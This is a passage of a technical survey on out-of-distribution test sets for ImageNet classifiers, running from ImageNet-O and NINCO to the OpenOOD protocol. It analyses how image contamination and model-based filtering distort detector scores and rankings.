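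ImageNet-1K's thousand classes also make it hard to find images that are certainly out-of-distribution. Scene photographs were a fairly safe choice for CIFAR-10 classifiers, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, all animals or vehicles. ImageNet-1K includes libraries, barbershops, greenhouses and volcanoes, so many scene photographs show one of its classes. It also includes bubbles and honeycombs, which appear in collections of textures. Some classes outside ImageNet-1K closely resemble classes in it, such as the Tyrannosaurus, which is excluded, and the triceratops, which is included. Anyone building an OOD set has to check the candidates against a thousand class names, and the sets from 2019–2022 differ mostly in how their builders did this.

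### ImageNet-O: images that a ResNet-50 got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-O in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. To their knowledge, it was the first OOD set made for ImageNet models. They wanted images that differ from ImageNet in class but not in style, so they took candidates from ImageNet-21K, which came from the same collection process, and removed everything in ImageNet-1K. They kept the images that a ResNet-50 assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence, then picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. Graduate students memorised the class lists so that they could exclude images that also showed an ImageNet-1K class.

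"Natural Adversarial Examples" tested detectors on the 2,000 OOD images of ImageNet-O and 10,000 ID images, the validation images of 200 ImageNet-1K classes. It scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, with OOD images as positives. Random guessing scores 16.7%, since 2,000 of the 12,000 test images are OOD. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) on a ResNet-50 scored 16.2%.

That score is not very informative by itself, because the filter kept only images on which a ResNet-50 was confidently wrong. A DenseNet-121 and a VGG-19, which were not used in the filtering, scored 16.1% and 16.8%, so the images are hard for convolutional networks in general. Larger and newer networks did somewhat better, with 18.0% for a ResNet-152 and 24.8% for DeiT-base, a transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K. Replacing MSP with MaxLogit made the results slightly worse across more than ten networks.

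Hendrycks and colleagues advised against testing models trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the ImageNet-O images, because they expected the test to become trivial. In their own experiment, however, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K reached only 21.9%. The overlap still makes such scores hard to interpret, as it does for the pretrained CIFAR networks of Fort and colleagues.

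To test whether classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K can detect unknown classes, Hendrycks and colleagues built the Species dataset from photographs of living things that ImageNet-21K does not cover. They introduced it in the paper that proposed MaxLogit. These classifiers have many more classes than the usual thousand, so scores on Species are not comparable with those on the other sets.

### Four sets chosen by class name

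Huang and Li built four test sets from existing datasets. For three of them, they selected classes that ImageNet-1K lacks and sampled images at random. They took 10,000 images of 110 plant classes from iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, and 10,000 images of 50 classes from each of the scene datasets SUN and Places. The SUN classes are all nature scenes, such as forests and icebergs. The fourth set contains all 5,640 images of Textures. The four sets cover species, scenes and surface patterns, and they became a common test for ImageNet detectors.

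The detector that Huang and Li were testing, the minimum others score (MOS), reduces the effect of having so many classes. It divides the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and fine-tunes the network so that each group has its own softmax with an extra category called "others". A photograph of a dog should get a low "others" probability in the animal group and high ones elsewhere. A photograph of something unknown should get a high one in every group. The score is therefore the lowest of the eight:

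$$S_{\text{MOS}}(x) = \min_k \, p^{(k)}_{\text{others}}(x).$$

The table shows AUROC for BiT, a ResNet-style network trained on ImageNet-1K. KL matching, one of the baselines, compares an image's softmax output with the average output for each class.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.6% | 78.3% | 76.8% | 74.5% |
| ODIN | 89.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 76.3% |
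| Energy | 88.5% | 85.3% | 81.4% | 75.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 46.3% | 65.2% | 64.5% | 72.1% |
| KL matching | 93.0% | 78.7% | 76.5% | 87.1% |
| MOS | 98.2% | 92.0% | 89.1% | 81.2% |

The plant species photographs were the easiest for most detectors, though one might expect such fine-grained classes to be the hardest. MOS beat every baseline except on Textures, where KL matching scored six points higher. MOS has an advantage over the post-hoc detectors because its training included a category for images outside each group.

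Choosing images by class name is quick but does not guarantee that each one is OOD. A photograph filed under "forest" may contain an animal from an ImageNet class. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, objected that a large portion of the Places and SUN images were indistinguishable from ID images, and that the "bubbly" textures overlap with ImageNet's bubble class. They dropped four overlapping categories from Textures, leaving 5,160 images. *In or Out?* (2023) found that many detectors work better than people had thought when the test images contain no ID objects.

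### OpenImage-O: checking image by image

Wang and colleagues built their own set, OpenImage-O, by having people inspect every candidate image. They started from the 125,436 test images of OpenImages, which were collected from Flickr without a predefined list of classes or tags. Such a list would have limited the range of subjects in advance.

Labellers could not compare every image with all thousand ImageNet classes, so a classifier picked the ten most likely classes for each candidate. They saw the most similar ImageNet image from each of these classes and decided whether the candidate belonged to any of them, or marked it "difficult". At least two people labelled each image independently, and only images that both called OOD were included. About one in seven candidates, or 17,632 images, were kept.

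The procedure is much more careful than reading class names, but it depends on the classifier. If an image shows an object from a known class, but that class is not among the classifier's top ten predictions, the labellers are not shown the right class and may label the image OOD. These mistakes would tend to involve known images that classifiers find hard, and a detector would be marked wrong for correctly accepting them.

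Wang and colleagues also argued that a test covering few subjects is easy to game. As a rough measure, they took the gap between the best detector's AUROC and the average of nine detectors on BiT, which was 5.6 points on OpenImage-O, 6.1 on iNaturalist, 10.5 on Textures and 14.4 on ImageNet-O. This measure is ambiguous, because a wide gap could also mean that a test is good at telling strong detectors from weak ones. The Residual detector is better evidence for their argument. It scored 97.7% on Textures but only 76.8% on iNaturalist, eleven points below MSP.

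### Does filtering by one model's errors bias the ranking?

ImageNet-O had the widest gap, perhaps partly because its images were filtered using MSP on a ResNet-50. Those images will be hard for any detector that tends to agree with MSP, but less so for one that makes different mistakes.

A toy calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that detectors A and B are equally good. Both give ID images scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and both give OOD images scores with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, so each has an AUROC of 86%. Now a dataset builder keeps only the tenth of the OOD images with the lowest scores from A. Their average score from A drops by about 1.75, to −0.25, and A's AUROC falls to 41%. If the two detectors' scores on OOD images are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the average score from B becomes

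$$1.5 - 1.75\,\rho.$$

B's AUROC falls to about 48% with a correlation of 0.9, but only to 76% with a correlation of 0.3. In the second case, B looks 35 points better than A, although the two were equal before the filtering.

The results that Wang and colleagues published on BiT allow a rough check. Residual, one of their baselines, measures how far an image's features lie from the subspace that holds most of the variation in the training features. ViM, their new detector, adds the energy score to it:

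$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \alpha \,\lVert h^{\perp}(x) \rVert + S_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

Here $h^{\perp}(x)$ is the part of the features outside the subspace, and $\alpha$ is a constant that puts its length on the same scale as the largest logit. All values in the table are AUROC.

| Detector | Input | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | softmax | 84.2% | 57.1% | 79.8% |
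| MaxLogit | logits | 85.7% | 63.0% | 81.7% |
| Energy | logits | 84.8% | 63.6% | 81.1% |
| Mahalanobis | features | 83.1% | 80.4% | 97.3% |
| Residual | features | 80.6% | 81.6% | 97.7% |
| ViM | features and logits | 91.5% | 83.9% | 98.9% |

The Mahalanobis and Residual detectors trail MSP slightly on OpenImage-O but beat it by more than 23 points on ImageNet-O. Wang and colleagues attribute this to information that the network's final layer discards. A network's features can vary in directions that leave the logits unchanged, and detectors that use only the logits miss that variation. Wang and colleagues also note that logit-only detectors lag on Textures, whose images were not selected based on a model's errors.

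Their explanation fits Textures better than ImageNet-O. On Textures, the gap arises because the feature-based detectors score 14 to 17 points higher than on OpenImage-O, while MSP loses about four. On ImageNet-O, the feature-based detectors score roughly the same as on OpenImage-O, and the gap comes from losses of 27 points for MSP, 23 for MaxLogit and 21 for energy. Filtering would produce this pattern, with the largest loss for the score used for filtering. RepVGG, another convolutional network, shows a similar pattern, with MSP losing 23 points and Residual seven.

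This is good evidence of a bias but not proof, because the images in the two sets also come from different sources. Running the same detectors on a random sample of the ImageNet-21K images from before the filtering would be a cleaner test. The size of the bias also seems to depend on the network. On a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, MSP lost 11 points between the two sets, Residual lost about four, and the ranking of the nine detectors hardly changed. That comparison isn't clean either, because the network had already trained on the ImageNet-O classes.

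ImageNet-O remains useful for checking whether a new detector fails on the same kinds of images as MSP. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, MSP on BiT accepted 97% of the ImageNet-O images, slightly worse than guessing. ImageNet-O is a poor basis for ranking detectors, especially on ResNet-50, the architecture used to filter its images. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) nevertheless compares detectors on it with a ResNet-50, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes it as a valuable benchmark.

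### The Semantic Shift Benchmark: choosing classes by distance

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, proposed the Semantic Shift Benchmark, a hard test built without consulting any model. It picks unknown classes by their position in an existing classification. The usual tests in open-set recognition were small, and Vaze and colleagues thought they lacked a clear definition of a class. If a classifier has learned "Labrador" and "British Shorthair", a poodle is unknown if the classes are breeds, but known if they are dogs and cats. Two training classes are too few to show which is meant, whereas training on a hundred bird species makes it clear that each class is a species.

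For ImageNet they used a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes. ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree, in which "elephant" sits below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". They defined the distance $d(u, c)$ between an unknown class $u$ and a known class $c$ as the length of the path between them in the tree, and added up the distances to all 1,000 known classes:

$$D(u) = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{ImageNet-1K}} d(u, c).$$

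They then sorted the unknown classes by $D$ and took 1,000 close ones as the hard split and 1,000 distant ones as the easy split. Each split has 50,000 images, and the hard split is widely known as SSB-hard.

A made-up tree with four known classes illustrates the arithmetic. Its root branches into animals, artifacts and plants. Animals divide into dogs, cats and rodents, artifacts contain vehicles, and plants contain flowers. The known classes are beagle and pug (dogs), tabby (a cat) and ambulance (a vehicle). The path from dachshund, an unknown dog, to beagle has two steps, up to "dog" and back down. The path from dachshund to ambulance has six, through "dog", "animal", the root, "artifact" and "vehicle".

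| Unknown class | To beagle | To pug | To tabby | To ambulance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dachshund | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Rat | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Hearse | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Tulip | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

Dachshund is the hardest class and tulip the easiest, as one would hope, but the order of the rat and the hearse shows a weakness of the method. A hearse looks much more like an ambulance than a rat looks like any of the four known classes, yet the rat counts as harder because it is moderately close to three of them. Summing over all the known classes makes unknown classes from crowded branches of the tree count as harder, even though a single lookalike is enough to fool a classifier. Using the distance to the nearest known class would put the hearse level with the dachshund.

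Vaze and colleagues graded each unknown class by its similarity to the nearest known class in the three smaller parts of the benchmark, which cover birds, cars and aircraft. For the birds, they compared species by how often each of 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, occurs in each species. For the aircraft, they used the naming hierarchy, so a hard unknown class belongs to the same family as a known one, as the A330-200 and A330-300 do. They started from networks pretrained on unlabelled scene photographs, because ImageNet contains some of the supposedly unknown birds and cars.

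The first ImageNet scores came from a ResNet-50. MaxLogit had an AUROC of 78.7% on the easy split and 72.8% on the hard one. ARPL+, a version of a leading open-set training method, had 79.3% and 74.0%. The five-to-six-point gap between the splits comes from which classes are unknown. The number of unknown classes mattered far less, since going from 1,000 random ones to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. This was evidence against "openness", the standard measure of difficulty in open-set recognition, which considers only the numbers of known and unknown classes. The paper's other main finding, a strong link between ordinary accuracy and detection, also held on these splits.

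Even on the easy split, MaxLogit's 78.7% is well below the 86.8% that Wang and colleagues reported for it on iNaturalist with BiT, although iNaturalist consists entirely of plants that ImageNet lacks. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it is consistent with Ahmed and Courville's criticism of cross-dataset tests. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) make the same point about Places, where semantic and covariate shift occur together, and use the Semantic Shift Benchmark to isolate the semantic shift.

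In the table, "mixed" means the images come from a different source than ImageNet, so the semantic shift comes with some covariate shift. Species is absent because it is meant for ImageNet-21K classifiers.

| Test set | Source | Size | Selection rule | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 2,000 images | confident errors of a ResNet-50, then selection by hand | mainly semantic |
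| iNaturalist | species photographs | 10,000 images, 110 classes | plant classes absent from ImageNet-1K | mixed |
| SUN | scene photographs | 10,000 images, 50 classes | nature scenes absent from ImageNet-1K | mixed |
| Places | scene photographs | 10,000 images, 50 classes | scene classes absent from ImageNet-1K | mixed |
| Textures | surface patterns | 5,640 images | the whole dataset | mixed |
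| OpenImage-O | Flickr, through OpenImages | 17,632 images | agreement of two labellers on each image | mixed |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | ImageNet-21K | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | large total distance in the class tree | mainly semantic |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | ImageNet-21K | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | small total distance in the class tree | mainly semantic |

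## 2023: test sets found to contain ImageNet objects

An OOD test set for ImageNet-1K should contain no objects from its thousand classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked about 400 random images from each of the common test sets for such objects. They counted an image as ID if one appeared anywhere in it, even in the background. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

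| Test set | Images with an ImageNet-1K object | Example of an overlap (ImageNet-1K class in brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | hayfield (hay) |
| Species | 57.0% | fungi (mushroom) |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% | |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% | |
| C-OOD | 38.2% | orange tree (orange) |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | king vulture (vulture) |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% | organ pipe (organ) |
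| Textures | 25.6% | bubbly (bubble) |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | analytical balance (scale) |
| Textures without four overlapping categories | 20.0% | striped things that are zebras (zebra) |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | |

C-OOD, ImageNet-1K-OOD and the 360 open-set classes all consist of ImageNet images from classes outside ImageNet-1K. With 400 images per set, the figures near 50% are uncertain by about five points either way, which is too little to change the broad order.

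The share of ID images in each test set depends mostly on how carefully people had checked the images. It is among the highest in Places and the Semantic Shift Benchmark, whose builders chose whole classes by name or by position in the class tree. It is among the lowest in OpenImage-O, where at least two people inspected each image. ImageNet-O contains 20% ID images even though graduate students had memorised the class lists to screen it. The iNaturalist plants include few ID images although Huang and Li also picked them by class name, presumably in part because ImageNet-1K has few plant classes and a close-up of a plant leaves little room for other objects. The audit did not include SUN, the other test set among Huang and Li's four.

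### Categorical and incidental contamination

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two ways in which ID images get into a test set. Categorical contamination occurs when a class in the OOD set is an ImageNet-1K class under another name, or a part of one. For example, a hayfield in Places shows hay, and a lagoon is hard to tell from ImageNet's seashore and lakeshore. Incidental contamination occurs when the class is suitable but a particular photograph also shows an ImageNet-1K object, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky or a plate in a photograph of table knives.

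A benchmark builder can find some categorical contamination by reading class names, but the names can be misleading. ImageNet's class tree comes from WordNet, a database of English concepts, and "police dog" is neither above nor below any other class of dog in it. A program that removes the classes above and below ImageNet-1K classes will therefore keep "police dog", even though most of its photographs show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class.

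The easy split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark contains the classes furthest from ImageNet-1K in the tree, yet it has more ID images than the hard split. Incidental contamination may explain this, because distance in the tree depends only on the labelled object, not on what else is in the photograph.

Whether the incidental cases count as contamination depends on a debatable definition of OOD. One image in the audit shows a flying fox, which ImageNet-1K lacks, with oranges in the background. A detector should flag this image if its purpose is to warn about unfamiliar animals, but not if its purpose is to check whether the classifier's answer "orange" is correct. The percentages in the table follow the second view and count both kinds of contamination together. Removing such images avoids the dispute, because an image with no ImageNet-1K object is OOD on either view.

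### How contamination distorts a score

Suppose that a share $c$ of an "OOD" set really shows ID objects. Let $a$ be the share of those images that a detector accepts, and $f$ the share of the truly OOD images that it accepts. Its measured false positive rate, with ID images as positives, is

$$\text{FPR} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f.$$

A perfect detector has $f = 0$. If it treats the contaminated images like any other ID images, it accepts 95% of them at the usual threshold. If half the set is contaminated, its measured FPR@95 is $0.5 \times 0.95 = 47.5\%$, so it appears to miss almost half the OOD images even though it rejects every image that is truly OOD.

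Contamination also lowers the AUROC of a perfect detector. It scores 100% against the truly OOD images but 50% against the contaminated ones, because those are ID images too. If a fraction $c$ of the OOD test set is contaminated, its overall AUROC is $1 - c/2$, or 75% when half the images are contaminated.

Contamination distorts the OOD-positive version of FPR@95 the most. To catch 95% of a half-contaminated set, the detector must flag all the truly OOD images and 90% of the contaminated ones. That threshold also flags 90% of the ordinary ID images. For a contaminated fraction $c$, the false positive rate is $1 - 0.05/c$, or zero if $c$ is below 5%. The table gives the best scores a detector can get if it scores all ID images alike.

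| Contaminated share | AUROC | FPR@95, ID-positive | FPR@95, OOD-positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (as in the iNaturalist plants) | 99% | 2% | 0% |
| 20.2% (as in ImageNet-O) | 90% | 19% | 75% |
| 41.6% (as in the hard split) | 79% | 40% | 88% |
| 50% | 75% | 47.5% | 90% |
| 59.5% (as in Places) | 70% | 57% | 92% |

Real detectors do not behave quite like this. On the easy split, MaxLogit with a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 78.7%, above the limit of about 73% that the audit's 53.4% implies. The contaminated images must therefore tend to get lower maximum logits than ordinary ImageNet photographs, which makes sense if many of the ID objects are small, half hidden or in the background. A network that recognises those objects better will lose this accidental advantage, so its AUROC on the contaminated set can fall.

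In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a Vision Transformer confidently recognises a pole beside an empty desert road, and the benchmark counts a false positive. A weaker ResNet-50 recognises nothing, has low confidence and is credited with rejecting the image. Such errors can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose half of a test set is contaminated. Detector A accepts 90% of the contaminated images and 30% of the truly OOD ones, while detector B accepts 50% of each. A makes better decisions on both groups, but its measured false positive rate is 60% and B's is 50%.

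More often, contamination hides differences between detectors. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1K, MSP accepted 69.4% of the sampled Places images and Relative Mahalanobis accepted 64.7%. Relative Mahalanobis is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector that subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images, so features that are unusual for every class count for less. On the images left after cleaning, the rates were 55.6% and 42.5%. The difference was only 5 points on the full sample, compared with 13 on the cleaned images, because both detectors accepted about 78% of the removed images, which made up most of the sample.

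The same thing happened with a Vision Transformer on Species, where cleaning lowered MSP's rate by 25.6 points and the Mahalanobis detector's by 33.2. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent false positives on Species contained an ImageNet-1K object. Most of its remaining errors were therefore errors in the test set, so further work on the detector could have done little to improve its score.

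### NINCO: 5,879 images checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult test set automatically, because the filter would have to be a detector good enough to solve the test. So they built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) by hand. They chose candidate classes, mostly from existing datasets, and researched each one using WordNet's definitions, Wikipedia and iNaturalist's classification. Then they looked at every image. The screen showed a Vision Transformer's top five predictions for each image to help them remember the thousand ImageNet-1K classes.

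An ImageNet-1K class often has several names, and the researchers required that an OOD image fit none of them. The orangutan class, for example, lists both the scientific name of the Bornean species and the plain word "orangutan", so photographs of Sumatran orangutans are not allowed. Northern elephant seals are allowed because they lack the external ears of the sea lions that ImageNet-1K includes. The researchers also removed ambiguous images and photographs that showed only an animal's tracks or remains.

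The resulting dataset has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 come from Species, even though over half of that dataset had turned out to be ID. The others include seven kinds of food, four kinds of object photographed in nursing homes, and classes with pictures collected from Flickr and similar sites. The makers checked all the images themselves instead of hiring labellers, which they think made their decisions more consistent. However, the whole dataset therefore depends on the judgement of the same few people. A viewing aid that shows five predictions can also leave out the right class, as the one used for OpenImage-O could.

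Results on NINCO vary widely by class. The best detector in the study, the Mahalanobis distance on a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, accepted none of the California pitcher plants as in-distribution but 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it mostly mistook for sea lions. The two animals look alike, but a classifier trained on ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of these pictures "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion", so the images contain enough information to tell them apart. The detector also failed on objects that people can distinguish more easily. It accepted 84% of the donuts, often mistaking them for bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which it mistook for burritos.

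Fifty-five of the 64 classes overlap with classes in ImageNet-21K, so the pretrained transformer may have been trained on labelled images of fur seals, for example, before the test. The CIFAR networks of Fort and colleagues raise the same doubt. Bitterwolf and colleagues scored the overlapping and non-overlapping classes separately and found no substantially different pattern, but the second group has only nine classes, so this is weak evidence that the overlap doesn't matter.

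### Averaging over classes or over images

NINCO's classes range from 31 images of the horse hoof clam to 176 of the two-toed amphiuma, a salamander. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute a score for each of the 64 classes and average the scores, so each class has equal weight. Pooling all 5,879 images would instead give the salamander almost six times the weight of the clam.

Averaging per-class rates can give a different result from pooling the images. The transformer with the Mahalanobis detector accepted 121 of the 176 salamander images (68.8%) and one of 33 images of a cyanobacterium (3.0%). The average of the two rates is 35.9%, but the pooled rate is $122/209 = 58.4\%$. The difference is much smaller over the whole dataset because most classes have about 100 images. The published average for this detector is 27.5%, and weighting each class's rate by its size gives just under 27%.

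That holds for AUROC and for FPR@95 with ID images as positives, because both are simple averages over the OOD images once the ID images are fixed. It does not hold for FPR@95 with OOD images as positives, because the threshold then depends on the OOD images, and in a pooled set the hardest few classes determine it. A single threshold that catches 95% of all 5,879 images has to be loose enough to catch fur seals, whereas a separate threshold for pitcher plants could be stricter. NINCO scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same averaging and the same choice of positives.

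### Changes in the rankings

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran eleven detectors on 26 trained classifiers. On the pretrained Vision Transformer, ViM had ranked first on the older test sets but ranked third on NINCO, with a mean FPR@95 of 32.6%. The Mahalanobis distance ranked first on NINCO with 27.5%, and Relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth to second with 31.2%. MSP was far behind at 51.9%.

The best network for a given detector also changed. With MSP, transformers pretrained to match images with captions did best on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt beat them on NINCO by less than two points.

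These changes do not show how much of the old ranking was due to contamination, because NINCO also contains different subjects, including many more animals than Places. Scoring the same images before and after cleaning is a better test of its effect, which the audit's cleaned samples make possible. They contain 2,715 OOD images from eleven older test sets, and Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting results on them alongside any results on the originals. Their overall conclusions about detectors and networks were similar on these samples and on NINCO. However, the samples are small. Only about 150 of the Places images remained after cleaning, so a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about four points, and small differences between detectors on a single cleaned set mean little.

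Among the newer detectors, only Relative Mahalanobis and two detectors based on cosine similarity to the class averages consistently improved on MSP across the 26 classifiers. On a ResNet-50, MSP accepted 72.4% of NINCO images and the better cosine detector 62.1%, while energy and the nearest-neighbour detector both accepted 77.9%. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein also posted a file with most of the results in the project's code repository, *NINCO*, so readers can look up individual detectors and classes without running a model.

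### Unit tests with synthetic images

A detector that can tell a fur seal from a sea lion should also recognise a plain black image as out-of-distribution. To check this, Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 sets of 400 synthetic images, which they call unit tests after the automatic checks programmers run on code. The images include plain black, white and grey frames, coloured stripes, several kinds of noise, and ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled. Some resemble inputs that occur in practice, since a broken or covered camera can produce a black frame.

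A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The researchers report the number of failures separately from the NINCO score, because an average over many classes could hide a 100% error rate on black frames. The table shows the share of images accepted on three tests, and "21K" marks networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Network and detector | Black | White | Horizontal stripes |
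|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (21K), MSP | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Vision Transformer (21K), Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision Transformer (21K), ViM | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 0% | 0% | 60.5% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Mahalanobis, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which did well on NINCO with the right network, each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. Failures can also be specific to one kind of input. ViM on the Vision Transformer accepted every white frame but only 0.5% of frames in random plain colours, so a test on random colours alone would have missed the problem.

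The unit tests are extreme far-OOD inputs, and the results show that a detector good at near-OOD images can still fail on far-OOD ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues advise checking each combination of detector and network individually. That seems sensible, since the same Mahalanobis formula made no errors on these three tests with one network and failed all of them with another.

### ImageNet-OOD: new classes from the same source

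NINCO removes ID objects but mixes its sources, so its semantic shift still comes with some covariate shift. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) criticized both NINCO and OpenImage-O for this in *ImageNet-OOD*. To isolate semantic shift, they took all their images from ImageNet-21K, which was also the source for ImageNet-O, and tried to remove the ID objects that had contaminated earlier test sets.

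They started with all the classes in a processed version of ImageNet-21K and removed them in stages. First they removed the ImageNet-1K classes and everything directly above or below them in the WordNet tree. "Frozen dessert" was removed, for example, because ImageNet-1K includes ice cream. They then removed all living things, because WordNet classifies organisms both by biology and by everyday groupings and doesn't properly connect the two. For example, "herbivore" is not an ancestor of cattle in the tree, although its photographs include cattle.

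The third rule addresses the problem, also raised by Vaze and colleagues, that the training classes may not show how broad a class is. For a network trained only on dogs and vehicles, a cat could be a new class or another member of a broad animal class, and in the second case the shift is arguably covariate. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues found where the branches leading to different ImageNet-1K classes meet in the tree. They replaced each class with a broader one just below such a meeting point and excluded everything under it.

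No rule could handle classes that look the same in photographs. Violas and violins are hard to tell apart unless they are side by side. Aqualungs and scuba divers are different classes, but nearly all ImageNet photographs of aqualungs, which are breathing equipment, show a diver wearing one. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours looking at 50 random images at a time to choose classes that a person can distinguish from those in ImageNet-1K. They then spent six hours removing mislabelled images. The finished dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

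Six hours for that many images is about two-thirds of a second each, if one person looked at every image once. ImageNet-OOD should therefore be better protected against categorical contamination, which the class rules target, than against small ID objects in the background. It also leaves out the animals and plants that make up more than half of NINCO's classes, so it cannot include fur seals and lookalike spiders, which are some of the hardest cases known. NINCO tests detectors on close lookalikes from mixed sources, while ImageNet-OOD tests them on new kinds of object with the source held nearly constant, a setting in which newer detectors improved little on MSP.

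### The same photograph in Places and ImageNet

Researchers continued to use the four sets of Huang and Li after the audit, especially for detectors based on vision-language models, which compare images with text. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) found a photograph of an igloo that is in both Places and the ImageNet validation set. The two copies have the same dimensions and line up exactly. Almost 73% of their colour values are identical, and the rest differ by amounts that re-saving the file would produce. Igloo is an ImageNet-1K class, so a test that uses both datasets requires a detector to accept one copy of the picture and reject the other.

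One verified duplicate shows that the two collections overlap, but not by how much. De la Jara and colleagues also ran a broader comparison using CLIP, a vision-language model that turns each image into a vector. They split the 50 validation images of each ImageNet-1K class in half, using one half as a gallery of 25,000 images and the other as 25,000 ID test images. They added 5,000 test images from each of the four OOD sets and measured how similar each ID and OOD test image was to its closest match in the gallery. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images, 93.7% to 99.3% of the OOD images also passed, depending on the set.

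De la Jara and colleagues say that those percentages are not contamination rates. The comparison measures whether an image resembles some ImageNet photograph, and an image can do that without showing an ImageNet-1K object. For example, a photograph of an unknown plant may closely match one of a bee on a similar plant. In the audit, only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plant images showed an ImageNet-1K object, but at least 93.7% of the iNaturalist plant images passed the similarity test.

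The result also partly reflects a weakness of the score. A detector that guessed at random would accept 95% of the OOD images at this threshold, so similarity to the nearest photograph carried almost no information. CLIP can separate many of the same images when it compares each one with the names of the ImageNet-1K classes instead. In De la Jara and colleagues' own test, a detector that did this accepted an average of 42.7% of OOD images on these four sets. The similarity test shows that these sets, which researchers had treated as far-OOD, are visually close to ImageNet, but it does not show that their labels are wrong.

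Because of these problems, De la Jara and colleagues used the OpenOOD v1.5 sets instead. This removes Places and SUN but adds the hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, where the audit had found 41.6% of the images to be ID. OpenOOD v1.5 pairs that split with NINCO as its near-OOD group for ImageNet, and its far-OOD group consists of the iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O. If NINCO is clean and the audit's rates apply, a perfect detector that scored all ID images alike would average an AUROC of about 90% on the near-OOD group and 95% on the far-OOD group. Contamination alone would then create a gap of about five points between the groups that better detectors could not close.

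## 2022–2024: OpenOOD's common protocol and its results

In the early 2020s, readers could seldom tell from published papers which of two detectors was better. Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 recent papers from the leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences and charted which OOD datasets each one paired with which ID dataset. The pairings followed no consistent pattern, and several papers still used the resized images that Tack and colleagues had criticised in 2020 for their processing artefacts.

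Using the same datasets would not have made all the results comparable. Some researchers tuned their detectors on images from the OOD test datasets, as Liang and colleagues did with ODIN, and others trained on such images, which tends to inflate the scores. Zhang and colleagues also complained that OOD detection and open-set recognition pursue the same goal under different names. Researchers in each branch had their own benchmarks and compared their methods separately.

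### Version 1: nine benchmarks and 35 methods

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) made the first attempt at a common protocol in *OpenOOD*. They pointed out that some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well, that details such as image preprocessing varied, and that some benchmarks were so saturated that a rise from 99.2% to 99.4% meant little. To address these problems, they put 35 methods in a single codebase and ran them under the same conditions. Of these, 22 came from OOD detection, 4 from anomaly detection, 3 from open-set recognition, and 6 from work on model uncertainty and data augmentation.

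The nine benchmarks came from the same fields. One used industrial inspection photographs, where the task was to find defects such as scratches. Four split the classes of one dataset, for example by training on six of CIFAR-10's classes and treating the other four as unknown. The remaining four each used all of MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1K as ID data and took near-OOD and far-OOD images from other datasets. Each ID dataset had a fixed type of network, from a small LeNet for digits to a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. If a method had adjustable settings, Yang and colleagues tried the five most common values and kept the one with the best AUROC on separate validation images.

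Post-hoc detectors, which can be added to a finished classifier, generally did at least as well as methods that change the training. The best near-OOD score on CIFAR-10, 93.1%, came from PixMix, a data augmentation method that trains the network on mixtures of images. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once and left the training methods out of the ImageNet tests, because they lacked the computing power. Small differences in their table may therefore be due to chance.

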